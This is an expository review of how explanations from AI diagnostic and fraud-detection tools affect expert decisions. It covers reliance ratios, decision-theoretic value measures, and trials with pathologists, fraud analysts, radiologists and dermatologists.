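To test the liver program, researchers would collect biopsies with known diagnoses, perhaps confirmed by the later course of the patient's illness. Pathologists would diagnose them in three conditions, or arms: from the slide alone, with the program's proposed diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and its heatmap. The program must be wrong on some slides, because otherwise a pathologist who followed it blindly would appear to have good judgment. The researchers must randomly assign slides or pathologists to the arms so that no arm gets easier slides or better pathologists.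 They would also score the program alone on the same slides.

| Comparison | What it identifies |
| --- | --- |
| AI output against expert alone | The effect of the AI's advice |
| Output plus explanation against output | The effect of adding the explanation |
| Output plus explanation against expert alone | The effect of the whole package, which may owe nothing to the explanation |
| Any arm against the AI alone | Whether the expert improves on the AI |

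*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged from records of past operations whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with an AI's risk estimates and explanations than with their own knowledge alone. The experiment did not test the estimates without explanations, so the estimates may have produced the whole improvement.

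Even with all three arms, an explanation might help merely because it is there, for instance by making people pause before they decide. A fourth arm with a sham explanation, such as a heatmap over random parts of the slide, can test for this, as a placebo does in a drug trial.

### Two reliance ratios

The accuracy of each arm does not show how people used the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have participants decide alone first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. On a yes-or-no question the first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the first judgment and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, because a person who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed may be relying on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet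 Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason. The cases of disagreement give two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgments that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first judgments kept against wrong advice / all right first judgments that met wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse, so neither ratio means much alone. Many earlier studies counted how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. That count includes cases people would have got right anyway.

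The procedure has a drawback, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. Having people decide alone first changes the task, and Buçinca and colleagues used this as one of their designs to reduce over-reliance. People may also stick to their first answer. Ratios measured this way could therefore make users look more independent than they would be in a clinic where the program's diagnosis is on the screen from the start. Researchers could instead estimate each first judgment from the answers of people who did the same cases without AI, but that is also an approximation.

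### A gain in accuracy that does harm

Suppose a pathologist diagnoses 100 slides. The program is right on 80 of them, and her first judgment is right on 70. She changes her mind only when she and the program disagree. (All the numbers are invented.)

| First judgment and advice | Slides | Finally right without explanation | Finally right with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
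| Only the program right | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Only the pathologist right | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 |

The explanation raises her accuracy by two percentage points. Her relative AI reliance rises from 0.50 (11/22) to 0.82 (18/22), but her relative self-reliance falls from 0.75 (9/12) to 0.33 (4/12). She now follows the AI's wrong advice in two thirds of the cases she would have gotten right on her own.

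In the 34 disagreements, she followed the program 14 times without the explanation and 26 times with it, but she became worse at telling good advice from bad. Without the explanation she accepted 50% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice, a gap of 25 points. With it she accepted 82% and 67%, a gap of 15 points. Her accuracy rose only because she followed the program more often and it is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for separating how often people follow an AI from how well they tell its good advice from its bad, and defines reliance as only the probability of following the AI's recommendation.

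Following the program every time would also give 80 right answers, so the pathologist with the explanation does no better than the program alone. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for beating it:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

RSR and RAIR are the ratios for self-reliance and AI reliance, IA is the number of cases in which only the human was right at first, and CA is the number in which only the AI was right. The left side counts the AI errors that the human catches, and the right side counts the good advice she rejects. These counts are 9 and 11 without the explanation, and 4 and 4 with it. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that do better than both the human and the AI, which is a stricter test than whether people tend to follow good advice and reject bad advice. She does not meet their standard with or without the explanation.

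Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose the program's errors are mostly missed cirrhosis, the pathologist's own are mostly false alarms, and accepting one of the program's errors does five times as much harm as any other mistake. If we leave out the 8 slides that nobody gets right, the explanation reduces her mistakes from 14 to 12. But she now accepts 8 of the program's errors instead of 3, so the total harm rises from 11 + (3 × 5) = 26 to 4 + (8 × 5) = 44.

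The explanation prevents 7 of the less serious mistakes and causes 5 of the more serious ones, so it does harm whenever a more serious mistake is over 1.4 times as bad as a less serious one. If it is five times as bad, the program itself does harm. Counting each less serious mistake as 1 and each more serious one as 5, the pathologist working alone would total 22 on these slides, all from less serious mistakes, and the program alone would total 60.

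### What experiments with the ratios found

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios in an experiment with 200 crowd workers, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the other also saw LIME's highlighting of the words that had influenced it. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

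The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39 (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 0.72 without it and 0.69 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. So the highlighting made people more willing to accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. People who trusted the AI more had higher AI reliance and lower self-reliance, as one would expect if trust makes people follow advice of any quality. The highlighting had no detectable effect on trust.

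*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) comes closer to the case of the invented pathologist. It found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that only scored features, and lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. Both intervals are wide, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

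A combined rate of appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the combined rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

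### How much an explanation could be worth

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be bad, the experts may already know everything it could tell them, or the task may leave no room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to separate these possibilities. They describe a task by the actions available to the expert, the possible states of the world, and a utility function u(a, s) that scores action a when the true state is s. They then ask what an ideal decision-maker would score if they knew all the relevant probabilities and always took the action with the highest expected score.

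If this ideal agent knows only how common each state is, its average score is

R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

If it also sees the features x of each case, such as the scan, it can choose a different action for each:

R_X = E over x of ( max over a of E[u(a, s) | x] )

No human who sees the same information can score higher than R_X on average. Guo and colleagues also compute R_H, the ideal agent's score when it sees only the decision that the human made without an explanation. B₁ and B₀ are the scores that real people achieve with and without the explanation.

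Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Suppose 40% of the patients have the disease. Ordering a biopsy for every patient averages 0.4 and ordering none averages 0.5, so R₀ is 0.5. Suppose also that the scans divide the patients into two equal groups, and that 70% of the first group and 10% of the second have the disease. The ideal agent orders biopsies only for the first group and scores (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60. A doctor who orders biopsies for half of the patients, and finds disease in 60% of those biopsies, scores 0.55. With an explanation, she scores 0.57.

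| Quantity | Formula | Value in this invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretic value: the most that anyone could gain from information about the individual case | R_X − R₀ | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value: the part of it that the human's decisions do not yet capture | R_X − R_H | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Behavioural value: what the explanation actually changed | B₁ − B₀ | 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 |

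The explanation achieved two fifths of the improvement that was still possible. Without the other two quantities, a reader of the study could not tell whether 0.02 was a good result.

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worthless to the ideal agent, because software computes it from the features and the model's output, and the agent already has both and can draw every inference from them. Anyone who expects an explanation to help therefore assumes that people fall short of this ideal. People may take in the evidence imperfectly, in which case an explanation can make some of it easier to use. They may also know the probabilities and still choose badly, in which case an explanation can help them judge whether the model is right this time. A person who knows nothing about the subject cannot judge the output or its explanation,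 and gains only if the explanation directly contains information about the answer.

For this reason, Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people verify the answer. An explanation that reveals nothing about the right answer may still help an expert make better use of her own observations, for instance by showing that the model is unreliable on similar cases.

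Researchers can compute the theoretic value from labelled data before they recruit anyone, then estimate the human-complementary value from a small pilot without explanations. Guo and colleagues did this retrospectively for two published experiments. In the one on fake hotel reviews, people working without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, examples by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words by 7. The intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10), so most of the benefit may not have come from highlighting the right words.

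In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own judgments already reflected, and their effects ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of two. A pilot study could have predicted that the explanations would help so little.

Two further applications are less convincing because no human made the decisions in either. For chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, a quarter of the baseline score. But the "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports, and doing no biopsy scored 0.5 whether or not the patient was ill, so a missed disease carried no extra penalty. In an audit of whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, a language model made the auditor's decisions.

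To use the framework, someone must also be able to define the true state of each case and have enough labelled cases to estimate the probabilities. With images, every case is unique, so an ideal agent fitted to the data would appear to get every case right. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but R_X then depends on the grouping. If the expert has information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looked, they add her decisions to the ideal agent's information. If people disagree about the utility function, Guo and colleagues compute the values for a family of functions and report the worst case.

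A more basic difficulty is that the theorem, though correct, assumes an ideal agent who already knows how reliable the model is and on which cases it errs. A pathologist does not know this and may want an explanation to find out, so the theorem leaves out part of what explanations are for.

These quantities also do not measure causability, which concerns understanding. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (Cope and McBurney, 2021) defines an explanation's effectiveness as the change in the recipient's understanding, but its formula contains terms that no computer can calculate.

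### Real tasks and substitutes for them

Experiments with experts are slow and expensive, so most evaluations use simpler methods. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation by how far each departs from actual use.

Application-grounded evaluation has domain experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it, and measures whether they do it better with an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline that few studies include: how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. For the liver program, that would mean adding a study arm in which the diagnosis comes with a colleague's twelve findings. If even those findings did not improve decisions, there would be little reason to blame the heatmap for failing to improve them.

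Human-grounded evaluation still involves people, but it uses a simplified task that laypeople can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and explanation, or say how the input would have to change to alter the output. Baer and colleagues used this method in their experiment with peaks and valleys. The method allows large samples and suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under severe time pressure.

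In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers assess an explanation without human subjects by computing a proxy for its quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the result of an erasure test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this method when earlier experiments with people have shown that the measured property matters, when the explanation method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

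The simpler levels of evaluation are useful only to the extent that their results carry over to real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat this as an open problem. They propose building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells, then looking for the factors that make tasks alike. These factors might include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the explanation concerns one case or the whole model. Each cell would require its own experiment, so they also suggest testing guesses about these factors on simplified tasks first.

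Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people's success at predicting an AI's output with the help of explanations did not indicate how well those explanations helped them make an actual decision. Someone reviewing a payment or a biopsy rarely has to predict the AI's output, since it is already on the screen.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Even an experiment with real experts and real cases can mislead if it differs from their work in other ways, as two studies of the same three fraud analysts show. An online retailer used a model to score each purchase for fraud risk. The system automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones, and the analysts reviewed the rest.

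Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 such purchases in three stages. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and then also an explanation listing the six variables that had influenced the score most. The explanations came from three methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is for models built from decision trees. The researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline.

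Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using purchases they had not seen. They kept the purchases' true fraud rate, 15%, and let the analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each arm had 500 purchases instead of 200 or 300. They also added arms with sham explanations, which listed either random variables or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

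The main change Amarasinghe and colleagues made was to measure the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They put the cost of an analyst letting through a fraudulent $100 purchase at $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking an honest $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because half of these customers will not pay another way ($50) and one in ten will take away future business worth $300 ($30). An honest $100 purchase that goes through is worth $400, including future business.

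| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
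| Data, score and random variables | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant variables | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

(Revenue and times are from the later experiment.)

In the earlier experiment, showing analysts the score seemed to reduce their accuracy, which fell by 11 points, and adding explanations seemed to reverse most of the drop. In the more realistic experiment, the score improved accuracy by almost six points, and explanations did not improve it further. Analysts took significantly longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. The sham explanations led to much the same decisions as the real ones.

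The contrast between the two experiments is slightly smaller than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, because they describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, while Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Neither experiment established that explanations made these analysts more accurate than the score alone did. The realistic setup reversed the earlier finding about the score and removed the impression that explanations could compensate for the score's effect.

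Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the earlier experiment misled the analysts. People who expect fraud in about one doubtful purchase in seven will be too lenient when the rate is one in two, and the analysts missed about two thirds of the fraud even without the score. But so many things changed between the experiments that nobody can tell which mattered.

Accuracy is a poor measure when 15% of purchases are fraudulent. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. If all purchases had the same value, that policy would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost. The improvement from the score is also smaller when measured in revenue. Most of it came from blocking fewer honest customers, which is the less costly mistake, and the fall in lost revenue from 9.5% to 8.9% was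 not significant. The weights used to calculate lost revenue are debatable because Amarasinghe and colleagues settled them after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts.

Most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations, each of which counted as ten extra minutes. With the score, analysts escalated 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved on the average purchase. The calculation also assumes that the senior colleague is always right.

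The analysts nevertheless became more confident. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 36% with LIME. Losses were also highest with LIME, though the difference could be chance. The analysts rated the sham explanations poorly, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this made no difference to their decisions.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they stopped using the explanations because one made no sense, and that they worked faster without them. Another had checked the explanations carefully against the data. The analysts wanted explanations they could verify quickly, and information on how accurate the explanations had been for earlier purchases.

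### Error rates, sample sizes and disputed answers

Researchers often include more AI errors in a study than the AI would make in use, because otherwise there may be too few to measure how people respond to them. If an AI is right 86% of the time, 16 hotel reviews would contain about two errors. A participant who guesses little better than chance would be right at first on only one of those, which is too few to calculate that person's relative self-reliance. But an AI that is wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin flip, and people who notice will follow it less.

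One could use the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues' experiment to estimate the effect of highlighting at the AI's real accuracy of 86%. If people and the AI erred independently, the AI would be right and the person's first judgment wrong in about 39% of reviews, and the reverse would happen in about 8%. If the ratios also stayed the same, highlighting would raise accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. This last assumption is weak, because people may respond differently to advice from a more accurate AI. It is safer to keep the real error rate in the experiment and collect more decisions.

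Detecting the invented pathologist's improvement from 78% to 80% with the customary 80% probability would take about 6,500 independent decisions in each arm. With 500 per arm, as in the later fraud experiment, the uncertainty about a difference in accuracy is nearly five percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm from the explanations. The uncertainty was greater for missed frauds, the most costly mistakes, because a realistic set of 500 purchases contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score and 38% to 41% with real explanations. That drop looks serious but may be due to chance.

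Five hundred decisions by three people, the retailer's entire staff for this work, support conclusions about those three but hardly about fraud analysts in general. With so few people, Amarasinghe and colleagues had to assign purchases to arms at random and let every analyst go through all the arms in the same order. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the sham ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. Giving each analyst a different order would have helped to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of practice.

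In medicine, experts may disagree about the correct diagnosis. Suppose that with the explanation, the pathologist accepts all the advice she accepted without it, plus 12 more pieces. Seven of these are right and five are wrong, so she gains two slides. If a second panel decided that the program was wrong on just one of the seven, the count would be six right and six wrong, and the gain would vanish. Researchers can have several experts label the cases without seeing the program's output, then check whether the result holds when they score it against each expert's labels separately. Dropping the disputed cases would remove the ones on which a pathologist most needs help.

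Most experiments are also too short for people to learn when to pay attention to an explanation. The fraud analysts normally receive regular feedback, including examples of their own mistakes, but received none during the experiment. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis, described earlier, suggests that this may matter a great deal. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose giving each arm a training period followed by a performance review, and counting only the decisions made afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues propose having people decide some cases without the AI both before and after working with it, reasoning that a user who accepts good advice may be learning from the AI more than judging it. The same test would show whether users had learned something false from an unreliable explanation.

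## Clinicians deciding whether to follow a recommendation

A clinician who receives an AI recommendation has to accept or override it for one patient, often within minutes and before anyone knows the right answer. She has evidence that the program lacks, such as what the patient told her, and the program may respond to patterns that she can't see. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that the clinician is also responsible for the diagnosis. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can give people this responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

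A clinician's decision is hardest when she and the program disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program judges correctly whether a mole is malignant in 90 of 100 patients and a dermatologist in 80, and that they err independently. They will disagree about 26 patients, and the program will be right about 18 of them. If she knows nothing more, she does best to follow the program every time, but she will then repeat all ten of its errors. An explanation helps if it lets her recognize any of the eight disagreements where she is right. If it did this perfectly, she would be right about 98 patients.

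To help a clinician decide whether to follow a recommendation, an explanation has to give a reason she can check. If the program calls a mole malignant because of grey patterns at its lower left edge, she can look for them. She may find that they are absent, that she had missed them, or that they have a harmless cause she knows from the patient's history. If the program only highlights the edge, she has to guess the reason, a problem Chanda and colleagues call the interpretability gap. She also benefits from knowing what information the program lacked, because her own judgment is most likely to add something there.

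### A heart-sound program that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when a reliable program begins to fail. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and its on-screen picture also came from different recordings.

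Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own, a design that Buçinca and colleagues used to reduce over-reliance. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it.

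Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided first answers of those who judged first had not become significantly less accurate. When an AI is always wrong on yes-or-no questions, its answers differ only from correct ones, so everyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

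Only six participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' trust in the AI fell by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, but sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgment before questioning the AI.

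The AI failed more abruptly than most clinical systems would. The blocks also always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The AI gave no reasons for its answers. If it had marked where in the heartbeat it detected a murmur, participants could have replayed that moment and caught false alarms. But this would not have revealed the murmurs it missed, which made up half of its errors in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues recommend adding explanations or indicators of uncertainty, but their experiment tested neither.

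### Explanations from a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations directly. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each received output from GPT-4, an older language model, in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

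Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the diagnosis alone nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

Part of the advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and on 13 when it gave a list and only the first item was counted. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they adjusted for whether the advice was right. It was not statistically significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed many of the cases where the advice could make a difference.

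Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their own figures support this only in comparison with the list:

| Format | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
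| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed its step-by-step reasoning about as often as they followed a bare diagnosis. The reasoning's benefit over the bare diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right. The list of five possible diagnoses did worst, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering a sixth. But the list was also wrong on a different set of cases, and its wrong answers may have been more tempting in some of them.

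### Named features on images of moles

Dermatologists have an established vocabulary for moles, so a program's explanations can use the same terms. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the program's diagnosis. In a second phase, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a feature and outlined it.

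Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). This gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to less than half an additional image judged correctly per dermatologist. Some of the gain may come from a second look, since everyone saw the images without explanations first.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Dermatologists looked harder at images when they disagreed with the program, whether or not they had an explanation. With the diagnosis alone, they fixed their gaze on an average of 19.6 points per image when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. On images where the program was wrong, the results with and without explanations did not differ significantly. Eye tracking can't show whether a dermatologist was testing the program's reason or looking for support for her own.

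In the earlier study by Chanda and colleagues, from 2024, 116 clinicians were 66.2% accurate without AI, 72.3% with the program's diagnosis and 73.2% with explanations as well. The gain from adding explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Explanations nevertheless raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the program by 18%. When the program was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, though this increase may also be chance (the interval for the change runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points).

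Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why the later study found a benefit. That study's program was more accurate, it showed only the explanation in which it was most confident, and participants did not have to rate their trust and confidence during the study. The two results are also compatible, since a true gain of about two points could produce measured gains of both 0.9 and 2.8 points.

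The change of program also affected how far the explanations could be trusted. The 2024 program diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two features that indicate melanoma, so the features it named determined the diagnosis. The 2025 program predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs of one network. It is more accurate, but the feature it displays may not have determined the diagnosis. The better accuracy result is therefore not evidence that dermatologists understood the program better.

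### Heatmaps and arrows on chest X-rays

Two older trials show how much depends on whether the advice is right. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They saw two cases without AI, three with a normal model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps over the X-rays.

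| Advice | Change from the baseline of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect and are unlikely to have restored most of the lost accuracy.

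The biased models relied on shortcuts. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age and is not a sign of pneumonia. The heatmap showed the error, but to recognise it a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was in effect using the patient's age, and conclude that its prediction was worthless. Pneumonia is also a reasonable diagnosis for an 80-year-old who can't breathe, so the prediction itself would not have made the clinician suspicious.

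Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested a clearer kind of explanation in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 223 physicians advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with arrows pointing to the abnormality, and told some that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among emergency and internal-medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12).

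All of the advice in this trial was correct, and a radiologist had drawn the arrows. A physician who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%, so the trial measured willingness to follow good advice. It can't show whether the arrows help physicians reject bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation.

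The evidence that non-radiologists benefit more is also weaker than the title suggests. The gain was statistically significant for non-radiologists and not for radiologists, but the two groups' gains differed by only about two points, and the analysis did not test that difference. Radiologists also had less room to improve because they were already right most of the time.

### Why the results differ

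The table below shows how much accuracy changed when the researchers added an explanation to the same kind of advice.

| Trial | Explanation | Errors in the advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 4 or 5 cases in 20 | +7.2 (0.3 to 14.2) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | List of five diagnoses | 5 to 7 cases in 20 | −2.5 |
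| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | One named and outlined feature | Ordinary errors | +2.8 (p = 0.013) |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | All detected features, named and outlined | Ordinary errors | +0.9 (p = 0.34) |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap | Ordinary errors | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap | Deliberate bias | +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) |
| Gaube and colleagues, non-radiologists | Arrows | None | +5.7 (p = 0.042) |
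| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | Arrows | None | +3.4 (p = 0.12) |

Explanations that gave a specific reason or location generally did better than heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

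Specific reasons are easier to check against the image. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a study of eye disease in diabetics, the program drew up to 12 boxes around the small patches of the retina that had contributed most to its diagnosis. The researchers warned the ophthalmologists that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, because the program also drew them on healthy eyes it had misclassified. An ophthalmologist who finds only healthy tissue in the boxes has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Clinicians could not check the heatmap over low bone density as directly, because the bones really were thin.

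The effect of expertise depends on what the user must already know to use the explanation. An arrow shows a physician where to look, which matters most to someone who reads few X-rays, while a named feature helps only those who know the term. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about examining moles gained most from explanations, while accuracy fell most among those who rarely examined moles this way. The 2025 study found no such relationship, but it measured experience in years of practice, and a dermatologist can practise for many years without using these terms much.

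The kind of error matters at least as much. When a program makes occasional random mistakes, an attentive expert may catch some of them from the image alone. A systematic bias is harder to catch because it produces plausible answers for a whole group of patients, and each case contains only slight evidence of the bias.

Some trials can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be brought under control. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they saw a model's predictions and SHAP explanations together.

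### What clinicians like and what would reveal an error

In *The explainability paradox* (2022), Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues surveyed pathologists about explanation formats, using the Ki-67 count as an example. Plass and colleagues cite this work to support interfaces that let pathologists request an explanation when they want one and ask "why" and "what if". They also cite it to warn that ambiguous explanations can contribute to confirmation bias, because pathologists read their existing beliefs into them.

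The formats differ in how well they would reveal a mistake. If the Ki-67 program misses pale positive nuclei, marks on individual nuclei show the mistake directly, while an uncertainty overlay shows it only if the program assigned those nuclei high uncertainty. A heatmap may stay dark over the pale nuclei, just as it would over tissue the program correctly excluded. A prototype of a positive nucleus would look correct and reveal nothing about the pale ones, but a pathologist who chose the clearest or most familiar picture could easily choose it.

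Other studies also suggest that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, although heatmaps have added little to accuracy in trials. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found all three formats about equally helpful, even though they made far worse use of the list when GPT-4 was wrong.

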